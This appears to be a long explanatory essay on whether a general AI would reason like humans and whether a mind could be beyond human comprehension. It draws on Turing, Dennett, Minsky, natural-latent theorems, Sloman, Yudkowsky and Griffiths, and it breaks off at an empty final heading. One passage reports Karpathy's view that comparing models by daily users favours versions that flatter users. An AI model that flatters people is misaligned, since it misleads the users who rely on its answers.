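# Would a general AI reason as humans do, and could a mind be beyond human comprehension?

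## The two questions and the terms they need

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested that a machine might do "something which ought to be described as thinking" but do it very differently from a person. He raised this as an objection to his own test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing observed that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A thinking machine might just as easily fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine can be built that plays the game well.

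The remark raises two questions. The question of likeness is whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, would reason as people do. The question of comprehension is whether there could be a mind that people could never understand, and whether that idea even makes sense. The definition of AGI leaves both questions open because it covers what a system can do, not how it does it. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) defined intelligence itself as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, which also leaves the method open. Shanahan emphasized variety because an agent that copes with an unfamiliar kind of environment shows an ability that a specialist program does not.

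Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. A pocket calculator adds by switching circuits between two states, which is nothing like what a schoolchild does, and engineers understand it completely. A calculator is not a mind, but it shows that an unfamiliar method can be intelligible. Reasoning like ours can also be too extensive for us to follow. A woman who forgot nothing and thought a million times faster than we do might take only steps that any of us could take. But in a single day she would get through some 2,700 years of thinking, and nobody would live long enough to read the record of it. Each answer is still evidence about the other, since we would at least not have to learn new concepts to understand a machine that used ours.

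### What it is to reason alike

In one sample exchange in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. A person who forgets to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds would make the same mistake.

Human-likeness here means how closely a system's responses, including its errors, match those of people given the same task. A careful clerk and a calculator agree on every sum, but this is weak evidence that they have anything else in common, because each sum has only one right answer and any sound method will reach it. Shared errors are stronger evidence because there are many ways to be wrong. A machine that drops carries, and drops them more often in long sums, resembles a tired clerk in a way that the calculator does not.

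The words "the same task" matter because people and machines are sometimes tested under different conditions. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a comparison between people and large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than the models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When he gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The apparent difference in reasoning was due, at least in large part, to the difference in how the two groups were tested.

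Reasoners can also be alike or unlike in procedure, and their answers may not reveal which. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a network that learns a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. A giant table of memorised sums cannot add in their sense, because it cannot answer a new sum. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it matches people by other means. The opposite mistake is anthropomorphism, which is reading human tendencies into a machine's output too readily. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it alongside what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", the refusal to see a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form. A machine whose procedure is alien may still be intelligent, though not in the way people are.

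Likeness in concepts is different from likeness in procedure. A child who has learned column addition only by rote follows the same procedure as a mathematician but lacks the concept of place value, so she doesn't know that the carried 1 stands for ten or a hundred. Two people who both have the concept may follow different procedures, one working from the right and the other from the left. In a neural network, the natural place to look for concepts is among its representations, the patterns of numbers inside it that stand for its inputs, although when a representation amounts to a concept is a separate question.

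### What it is to comprehend a mind

Comprehension also comes in several grades. The example of a modest chess player watching a far stronger program can illustrate them.

She cannot predict the program's next move. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, anyone who could predict exactly where it would move could play at least as well by making those moves herself. Yet the stronger she thinks the program is, the more confident she is that it will win. Suppose that before each move she writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is, and a second machine picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Her predictions for each move are then the same for both machines, but she would still bet on the program to win and the second machine to lose, so she knows something about the program that her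 move predictions don't capture.

She knows that the program has an aim, which the lottery lacks. Interpretation means making sense of a being by assigning it beliefs, aims and meanings that fit what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) illustrates this with a chess computer. One might predict the machine's moves from its physical state, by tracing currents through the circuits, or from its design, by following the program's instructions. But the best machines of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in either way. One could still predict a move by asking which would be most reasonable given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the machine had about the position. Dennett claimed that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer worked when nothing else did, not that the computer really had them.

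Dennett acknowledged that the method is precarious. It fails if the program has a flaw that makes it play badly, and it can't predict the exact move if the spectator is too weak a player to work out the best one. But it needs surprisingly little common ground. Dennett imagined a distant planet whose inhabitants could be completely unlike humans. If natural selection shaped them, a visitor could work out what they need to survive, which information would help them get it, and so what they probably believe and want. The visitor would need to bring only the notions of rationality, perception and action. The notion of rationality assumes a lot, though, since Dennett also held that such creatures, being rational, would share our belief in logical truths.

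A third grade is following a mind's reasoning step by step. Our spectator can check that every move is legal. Given the program's record of the positions it examined, she could in time check those too, and still she might have no idea what was going on. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1905) made this point about proofs in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*. A logician may divide a proof into many elementary operations and find each one correct. Poincaré argued that he still hasn't understood the proof, even if he can recite all the operations in order, because he doesn't grasp what makes it a unity. Poincaré compared such a reader to someone who watches chess knowing only how the pieces move. Understanding the game means knowing why the player moved one piece when the rules allowed him to move another.

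The fourth grade, grasping the concepts, means having the ideas the reasoner used to choose its steps. A strong player watching the same match sees a weak square or a premature attack where our spectator sees only a bishop moving.

The four do not form a hierarchy in which each includes those below it. Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. The program was unpredictable from the outside, but it was not mysterious to Turing, who had written it. Conversely, someone who has seen a neighbour leave the house at eight every morning can predict him very well but may have no idea why he goes.

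Each grade can also be out of reach in two senses. Something is beyond comprehension in practice if people lack the time, memory or tools to understand it. It is beyond comprehension in principle if they could not understand it even with unlimited time, paper and patience, as long as they kept the kind of mind they have. Dennett called a physical prediction of the chess computer a "pointless and herculean labor" that would still work in principle, so it is beyond us only in practice, as is the woman who thinks a million times faster than we do. A mind would be beyond us in principle if it used concepts that no human could form, however long they were taught. Philosophers say that a mind is cognitively closed to a truth or property if it can never form the concepts needed to grasp it. Much of the dispute over incomprehensible minds is about whether human minds are closed to anything in this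 way, and examples of greater speed or size cannot settle it.

### Coherent, possible, likely

The idea of an incomprehensible mind is coherent if it contains no contradiction. In chess, for example, a player who wins every game against every opponent, including exact copies of itself, is an incoherent idea, because two copies cannot both win the game they play against each other. An engine that sends its moves faster than light is a coherent idea, but physics as we know it does not allow one. An engine that always resigns on its tenth move is possible and easy to write, but unlikely to appear at a tournament.

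Coherence, possibility and likelihood are separate matters, and different kinds of evidence bear on them. Conceptual argument settles coherence. The philosopher Donald Davidson, for instance, argued that nothing could count as having thoughts unless it were possible to interpret it. If he was right, a mind beyond all interpretation is a contradiction in terms, whatever experiments show. Possibility depends on the laws of nature and on what minds and machines can be made of, while likelihood depends on what people are building and how. Turing was asking about possibility when he asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in the imitation game, and he said expressly that he was not asking about the computers then available.

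The grades matter here as well. The idea of a mind that nobody can predict is coherent, and examples are common, as the chess program shows. But defending that idea does not defend the idea of a mind that nobody can interpret, which is the one Davidson attacked.

### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence about how artificial systems reason now comes from large language models, and much of the argument about whether they reason like humans depends on how developers train them.

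Training starts with text prediction. Developers take a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and run an enormous amount of text through it, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this stage as giving the model rich representations and broad knowledge of the world. The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common in writing.

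Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a problem solver. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sorts the methods by what they teach. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form by training the model on instructions paired with good replies, so that it learns to produce similar ones. Preference tuning teaches taste. In a common version, described in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), people pick the better reply in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model can then score far more replies than people would have time to read. The language model trains on its own scored replies much as it did in text prediction, except that each reply is weighted by its score, so high-scoring replies become more probable. Learning from rewards in this way, rather than from examples to copy, is called reinforcement learning.

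The remaining method replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by running code against a test or comparing a number with the known solution. According to *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), such rewards have substantially improved performance in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, but it remains unclear how to train models past the level of human experts on "fuzzy" tasks, where no program can objectively verify the result.

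The difference between these training methods matters for whether a model would reason as humans do. Text prediction rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes, while a checker rewards any reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Turing noted that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. The model's reasoning may still stay close to human reasoning, because reinforcement learning ordinarily starts from a model already trained on human text, but the checker's reward doesn't require it to.

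Reinforcement learning of this kind has also changed what models do before they answer. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if they must answer at once. Each token the model writes gives the network another round of computation and more text to build on, so a model can solve a problem it would otherwise fail just by writing for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls systems that work this way "reasoning systems" and finds that their gains are especially large in mathematics, coding and science.

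People who hope to follow a machine's reasoning step by step can read its chain of thought when it is in plain English, but a model can also do the extra computation without words. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces any text. In one test sentence, someone put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, and after more rounds, without having written any text in between, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

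Even with an ordinary model, developers write the training procedure, not the method the model uses to reach its answers. That method lies in billions of numbers that were adjusted by training, not chosen one by one by a person. Turing expected this of any learning machine, writing that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside, although still able to some extent to predict what it would do.

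## The view that any general intelligence would come to think much as we do

Developers do not choose how a trained network reaches its answers, but perhaps only a few methods work. If so, minds with nothing else in common might still come to reason alike, because they live in the same world and face many of the same problems. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made this argument about extraterrestrials in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He expected that people could converse with any aliens willing to cooperate, because both sides would think in similar ways. He called his arguments for this "very weak" but, for brevity, wrote as if they were stronger.

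Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems quickly. He estimated that evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people needed only hundreds of person-years. He didn't count corals as intelligent, even though they build on a larger scale than the Pyramids, because they cannot take on new kinds of problem. His claim is about beings that can work on almost any kind of problem, so it also applies to AGI.

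### Limited resources and simple ideas

Minsky's principle of economics is that every mind has limited space, time and materials, and can cope with those limits only if it has symbols for objects, causes and goals. If a scene has 50 features that may each be present or absent, about a quadrillion combinations are possible. A mind that stored every scene whole would almost never meet the same one twice, so nothing it learned from one scene would help it in the next. If it divided scenes into objects, it could recognise yesterday's dog in a different garden. Minsky used this argument against the suggestion that aliens might perceive the world as a seamless whole. He compared a memory of whole scenes to a hologram, which matches another only if the two entire scenes are almost identical.

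His argument about causes is similar. When many small influences combine to produce a change, the number of combinations to track grows exponentially, making prediction hopeless. A mind therefore has to look for parts of the world that mostly contain an action's effects, and to attribute each change to a particular cause. For goals, Minsky pointed to the General Problem Solver, a theory from the late 1950s in which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described how to make progress by replacing a problem with easier ones. He couldn't prove that every intelligence must work this way, and argued only that nothing of comparable power was in sight in 1985. He added that any general intelligence must be able to treat one of its own thoughts as a single thing and think about it, much as a sentence can contain another sentence as a clause.

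The counting argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Minsky drew. A learner must ignore most of the differences between scenes, or what it learns from one will never apply to another. But the argument doesn't establish which differences it must ignore, so a learner might divide the world into pieces quite unlike dogs and gardens.

The principle of sparseness partly closes that gap. According to Minsky, when two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things will tend to be identical. He illustrated this with very small Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules, so writing out all the possible lists one after another will eventually produce every possible program. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the first few thousand. Some just stopped, many erased their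 input, and most soon got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky saw this as a fragment of arithmetic and called these few A-machines.

Minsky thought that a way of counting similar to ours, but not the same, would need a much more complicated machine, and that any search would find many A-machines, which count as we do, before it found such a machine. Evolution and the growth of a mind are also searches, and both tend to try simple combinations first. He therefore expected every intelligence to arrive at arithmetic.

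A general intelligence also could not arrive at a slightly different arithmetic. Suppose that a people had no number 4 and counted 1, 2, 3, 5. If two and two made 5, then 5 would be even, and so would 7 and 9. Correcting all the other sums to match would produce ordinary arithmetic under new names. Or suppose that 139 and 145 were the same number. Then 6 would equal 0, and 4 plus 5 would be 3. That is the arithmetic of a dial with six marks, which works for things that repeat in a cycle but not for counting sheep. Minsky's explanation is that a short list of rules can have a vast number of consequences, but there are few short lists, so a small change in the consequences will hardly ever correspond to a small change in the rules.

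Minsky described the search as an anecdote and did not report how many machines behaved in each way. His result may also depend on his choice of machine. Adding a symbol to a string is about the easiest thing for a device that writes on a tape, and another simple device might produce something else first. The rigidity of arithmetic is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the search. It is hard to see how a mind that counted separate things could have a number system that disagreed with ours.

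Few other ideas are so rigid. Minsky wrote that sparseness "has to fail" at some point, because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. He also warned that we are bad at telling which of our ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy, but it takes very complex machinery in the brain that we are hardly aware of. He allowed that his arguments might hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution, while beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. We might not be able to communicate with aliens who had gone far beyond that, except perhaps about how they keep account of space and time.

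### Hard tasks and few solutions

Minsky started from the simplest machines, but one can also start from difficult tasks and ask how many ways there are to do them. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, did this to explain why artificial networks that learn to recognise objects come to resemble the primate visual system. They proposed the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike those systems are likely to be.

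Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second. Many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. Sorting photographs of real scenes into a thousand kinds of object is much harder. A network has to recognise a cup from any angle and in any light, without mistaking a bowl for one, and few network designs can do that.

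Cao and Yamins admit that their principle is a tautology, since adding requirements can never enlarge the set of systems that meet them. Their claim that the remaining systems will be alike is not a tautology, because a hard task may rule out nearly every system and still leave some that differ greatly. Hovering is difficult, and hummingbirds and helicopters both do it by pushing air downwards with moving wings or blades, but they are unlike in almost everything else. This example does not refute Cao and Yamins, who claim likeness only in what matters to the function, but it suggests how abstract the likeness might be between two minds that can both do physics.

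They also caution that a feature may be widespread because of a historical accident and not because the task requires it. Several lineages evolved fins independently, which is good evidence that the demands of swimming explain them. Only one lineage has produced human reasoning, so we can't make the same comparison. Minsky assumed that humans, as the first on Earth to develop a large intelligence, had probably done it in some likely way. But with a single case, nobody can tell which features of our thinking are required for the task and which are accidents of our history.

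Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned a version of the principle into theorems. A neural network works in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then bends them, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. Suppose that two networks match loosely both before and after such a bend, meaning that stretching, mixing and shifting the numbers in one network can produce those in the other. These operations cannot add or remove a bend. So wherever a unit in one network bends its input in a way that matters later in the network, some unit in the other must bend at the same place, and the two networks match unit for unit, apart from scale.

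Yamins and Nayebi then prove that if two networks without redundant units agree loosely at the last layer, they also match closely at the earlier layers, except in rare special cases. The numerical settings of two such networks may still differ, because many settings can carry out the same computation. The proof depends on the absence of redundant units, which Yamins and Nayebi have not established for brains or for large artificial networks. It also depends on training not steering networks towards the special cases. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but leave the question to future work.

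The theorems are also hard to apply to people and machines because they are about two solutions to the same task. Evolution shaped people to find food and raise children, while a base model only had to predict text. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their claim from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which is that networks with different tasks, such as handling images and predicting text, still come to represent the world similarly because it is one world. Yamins and Nayebi expect the guaranteed agreement in such cases to be much weaker, and the support for it so far comes mostly from measurements, not proofs.

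### Concepts that two minds can translate

Two minds with different tasks might still need the same concepts. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair. Wentworth, who has developed this idea over several years, holds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of minds will settle on roughly the same ones.

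In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a related result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly. As the philosopher W. V. Quine stressed, two theories can make the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. So Alice can't assume that her variable corresponds to anything in Bob's model.

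Suppose the observations are 2,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias. X₁ is the first 1,000 flips, X₂ is the other 1,000, and Alice's variable Λ is the bias, the chance of heads on any flip. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias satisfies this exactly. After seeing 700 heads in the first half, someone who doesn't know the bias can expect about 700 in the second, but someone who already knows that the bias is 0.7 learns nothing more about the second half from the first.

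Redundancy means that either observation is enough by itself to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

The bias satisfies this only approximately. If it is 0.7, each half will contain 700 heads, give or take about 15, and either half will usually be enough to estimate the bias to within three percentage points.

If Alice's variable Λ is natural, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. When the conditions hold exactly, fixing the value of Bob's variable makes X₁ and X₂ independent, by mediation. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent, since each depends on only one of them. But both equal Λ, so they always equal each other, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's variable therefore determines the value of Alice's.

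Bob might think in odds, 7 to 3, where Alice thinks in probabilities. Or he might have no notion of bias and keep the full list of the first 1,000 flips. That list satisfies mediation trivially, because once it is known, nothing uncertain remains in X₁ that could correlate with X₂. Either way, we can work out Alice's figure for the bias from what Bob has, at least approximately.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

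The theorem tolerates small errors. To measure these, Wentworth and Lorell use the median of the first 1,000 flips, a cruder quantity than the bias that shows only whether heads or tails came up more often. If all biases are equally likely at first, someone who has seen only the second 1,000 flips has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

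Temperature is a more useful example. Every small chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature reading, which is redundancy. Chunks that are far enough apart have almost nothing else in common, which is mediation. So a mind that made the same predictions about those chunks as we do, and had a variable that explained the link between them, would have the information we call temperature.

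The guarantee holds in only one direction. Alice can work out the bias from Bob's list, but nobody can recover the list from the bias. If Alice is a person and Bob a machine, her natural concepts are functions of whatever the machine uses to explain the same observations. The machine's concepts are guaranteed to be functions of hers only if they are natural too, and then each set determines the other.

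### What the theorem leaves open

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviewed Wentworth's earlier work and found several gaps. One objection was that some of his results held only in the limit of infinite distance, while most useful concepts describe things that matter only nearby. The speed at which a gear turns, for example, matters to a person standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem meets this objection because it applies to any two observations and gives explicit bounds on the error.

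Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up what they observe, which leaves another of Chan, Lang and Jenner's objections unanswered. Suppose that two particles on a line are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. The position of each particle then reveals which side both are on, so this information is redundant. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the redundancy disappears if we instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The assumption is plausible for gases and gears, where one might argue that physical influences are local and so the world is already divided into neighbouring regions. But physicists routinely use centres of mass, and a machine whose observations are text or share prices has no such regions to go by.

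A natural latent may also not exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. If Alice and Bob flip the coin only twice, the second flip has a two-thirds chance of matching the first, again assuming that every bias was equally likely. The bias explains this link but can't be determined from either flip. Nothing that can be learned from each flip separately would explain the link, so there is no natural latent. Alice may think in terms of bias and Bob in terms of something else, and they can agree on every prediction with no guarantee that either can translate the other's concepts.

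A general intelligence is likely to share our concept of temperature because the same information about temperature is available in so many places. It is less likely to share concepts that people apply to rare or very varied cases, and some of these matter a great deal. Chan, Lang and Jenner call a world where human values are natural abstractions "especially fortunate". They also note that concepts such as agency seem closer to mathematical abstractions, which the theory does not directly cover, than to physical ones like trees.

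No theorem shows that a mind would use a natural latent, even where one exists. The argument that it would is again Minsky's principle of economics. Bob's list of 1,000 flips takes 1,000 bits to store, but the number of heads, which is all he needs to estimate the bias, fits into ten. A natural latent contains no more information than any other variable that explains the link, so Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to favour it. This expectation is an intuition about efficient minds, and a mind with spare capacity would have less reason to save space.

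Chan, Lang and Jenner separate this from a further claim in Wentworth's hypothesis, that any general intelligence can learn any natural abstraction once it encounters the thing itself, as a person who has never seen snow learns what it is from a few examples. The theorem about Alice and Bob does not establish this further claim, because it is about what one variable determines, not what anyone can learn. If the claim is true, an AGI's concepts would not be fundamentally alien to us, though some might be too detailed for our brains. The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of explanation.

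One variable may also determine another that is impossible to work out from it in practice. The product of two large prime numbers determines the primes, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. If Bob stored only the product and Alice thought in terms of the primes, his variable would determine hers, but she could still be unable to extract it. Chan, Lang and Jenner make this objection with a similar example from cryptography. Yamins and Nayebi have a stronger result here, because the map between their two networks uses only stretching, mixing and shifting, so it is easy to compute. But they prove it only for networks of similar design that have no redundant units.

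The theorem also does not settle how a mind divides its information into concepts. We describe a gear by its speed and its temperature. Another mind might use two quantities that each mix speed and temperature. We could calculate speed and temperature from the two quantities together, but neither would correspond to any concept of ours. Wentworth's hypothesis includes the claim that minds avoid such mixtures, but Chan, Lang and Jenner observe that none of the results they reviewed showed this.

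A mind that shared our concepts could still reason with them differently. Alice might estimate the coin's bias by keeping a tally of heads, while Bob might imagine a thousand possible coins and discard those that fit the flips worst. They would have the same concept and, if both worked carefully, would reach nearly the same estimate. But they would make different mistakes, since Alice might lose count and Bob might discard the right coin too early. The theorem doesn't cover such differences because it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions.

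## The view that human reasoning is one kind among many

Many researchers think human reasoning suits the circumstances in which people have to think, and that a mind in other circumstances would reason differently. In the same way, Alice might keep a tally because she has little memory to spare, while Bob might imagine a thousand coins because he has plenty. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher, gave the idea its usual name in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Shanahan, who took up the phrase, includes in this space the minds that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and any that AI researchers might build.

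Sloman (2010), in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, proposed studying the space of possible minds by comparing designs with niches, by which he meant sets of requirements that a mind has to meet. He expected there to be even more artificial designs than biological ones, because artificial designs have fewer constraints.

Some differences in design affect what a mind can think about. A purely reactive system responds to what it senses and to its own internal state. It can steer a robot around an obstacle, but it can't represent a situation it isn't sensing. Sloman believes that the vast majority of organisms have only reactive mechanisms. A fully deliberative system can put together several possible courses of action and compare them before acting. People can also monitor their own thinking and change course, for example by dropping an approach that isn't working. Sloman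 calls this metamanagement. No mind can monitor everything it does, because the monitoring would need monitoring too, without end. Every mind therefore leaves some of its own workings unmonitored, and which ones might differ between minds. Another mind might be able to inspect how it recognises a face, which people can't do, but fail to notice that it has spent an hour on the wrong problem.

Sloman also imagined a mathematician without a body that only looks for conjectures and proofs. It would never have toothache or feel the effort of walking uphill, but it might grow anxious when a proof looked flawed and be delighted when it solved a hard problem. Sloman saw nothing inconsistent in this. He recalled nearly becoming such a system as a student, when he spent a week or two mostly lying on his back with his eyes shut, trying to prove a theorem in set theory. The example supports similarity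 to human reasoning as well as difference from it, because this strange being thinks about proofs much as Sloman did.

Shanahan stresses that traits found together in people may occur separately in machines. An AI might be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer. More recently, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asked whether any defensible conception of consciousness could fit chatbots built on language models, which have no bodies. He wrote that finding one would illuminate a region of the space "at the very edge of the void of inscrutability". His question is about experience, though, and a mind with experience unlike ours, or with none, might still reason in familiar ways.

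### The size of the space

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that the space of possible minds is so large that we should resist generalising about all of them. Even if we consider only minds that can be fully specified in a trillion bits, there are 2 to the power of a trillion ways to set those bits. A claim that every such mind does something therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. He compared having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck. Humans resemble one another because a species that reproduces sexually can't vary too much, but he saw no such reason for two AI designs to be similar.

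Yudkowsky thought people overlook this variety because they put themselves in the other mind's place. He gave the example of old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had probably never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive.

Yudkowsky's number counts specifications, not kinds of mind. Most strings of a trillion bits specify nothing that could think, and two strings that differ only in a part the program never uses specify the same mind. Minsky and Bobrow's search also found far fewer kinds of behaviour than machines. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them, but infinitely many things can still have a great deal in common, just as all even numbers are divisible by two. A claim about all minds can be true however many minds there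 are if something about the task guarantees it, as counting separate things seems to guarantee ordinary arithmetic. Most human habits of thought have no such guarantee, so Yudkowsky's warning still applies to them.

Even if most possible minds are strange, that doesn't show that anyone will build a strange one. Nearly every novel-length string of letters is gibberish, but novels aren't, because novelists don't pick letters at random. A reader calling himself stcredzero made this objection when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reopened Yudkowsky's argument for discussion. He granted that the range of possible AIs is practically boundless, but asked about the ones that people could invent in the near future.

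In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that chemistry and historical accident constrain our brains, while technology has opened up a vast range of designs and can explore it much faster than evolution did. But she also thinks that some of the first superintelligent AIs may be roughly modelled on brains, as neural networks are, so we might understand their structure in outline. Later ones might redesign themselves beyond recognition. For the first AGI, at least, the range of possible minds matters less than what its developers select for.

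### What selects minds

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *The space of minds*, compared the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Natural selection gave animals a drive to stay alive, reproduce and gain status, along with innate fear, anger and disgust that help them survive. Social life made them devote a lot of brain power to what others think and whose side they are on.

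Language models face other pressures, the largest being to imitate human text. Karpathy thinks reinforcement learning also trains them to guess the task behind a prompt in order to get the reward. Companies also compare versions of a model by their number of daily users, which favours versions that flatter users. Karpathy says commercial evolution has shaped these models much more than biological evolution has.

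He also expects their abilities to be more uneven than an animal's. An animal that fails at any of the tasks its life depends on will die, so natural selection favours all-round competence. Language models were not eliminated for failing at simple tasks, such as counting the letters r in "strawberry", which many once got wrong.

Karpathy's links between pressures and traits are plausible, but he doesn't test them, and most of the traits are drives and social habits, not ways of reasoning. One of his pressures, training models to imitate people, also favours likeness to humans. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him as saying that developers are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals, because they use this kind of training instead of evolution. Imitation can still produce a mind similar to ours, and developers use it to make models resemble people.

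### Limited time, computation and communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, derives particular features of human thought from three limits. People have little time to learn, have one brain of fixed capacity, and can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Machines need not have these limits, although other animals do.

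People have to learn from limited data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to see them, and even a whole lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3, by contrast, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text in 2020. Griffiths estimates that a person speaking at 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say as much. Because people can't get more data, they depend on good inductive biases, meaning everything other than the data that influences a learner's conclusions. A newborn gazelle, for example, can run almost at once because evolution has supplied nearly everything it needs to know about running. AI developers can often buy more data instead, which tends to be easier than working out the right biases and building them in.

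Shanahan saw the difference when he ran a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games. In Space Invaders, the program moved its gunship about uselessly for hours before it became very good at the game. Human players think about objects, how they move and what happens when they meet, and Shanahan thought the program had no such understanding. Minsky had argued that a mind with limited resources must divide the world into objects. If Shanahan was right, a program that can practise for long enough may become superhuman at some games without doing so, although that doesn't show that a general intelligence could.

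According to Griffiths, people break problems into parts because they have limited computation. Computer analysis has shown that 20 moves are enough to solve any scrambled Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers take around 50, because they go through intermediate stages, such as completing one side. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves, and a short booklet can explain the whole method. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic table with little underlying structure. He explains in a similar way why some moves by Go programs seemed alien to experts. The programs chose those moves for a small expected advantage many turns later, while the experts were looking for a more immediate goal, which the moves didn't have.

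People can't copy their brains, so they have to teach, talk and write. Griffiths suggests that this can let a society do better than any of its members. If each person holds just one hypothesis, and the next generation tends to learn from those whose hypotheses best explained the evidence, then over time the share of people who hold each hypothesis will roughly match the probability an ideal reasoner would give it. This happens even though nobody compares all the hypotheses. Machines that can transfer their memories directly have less need for language or teaching, and Griffiths thinks they might lack both.

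He allows that a machine could be in our position. A space probe that had to explore by itself, with little power and a slow link to Earth, would face many of the same limits, and he would expect it to have characteristics similar to ours. An AGI in a data centre would have to handle as wide a range of tasks as people do, but it could use far more power and run as many copies of itself as its owners could pay for.

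### The cost of thinking

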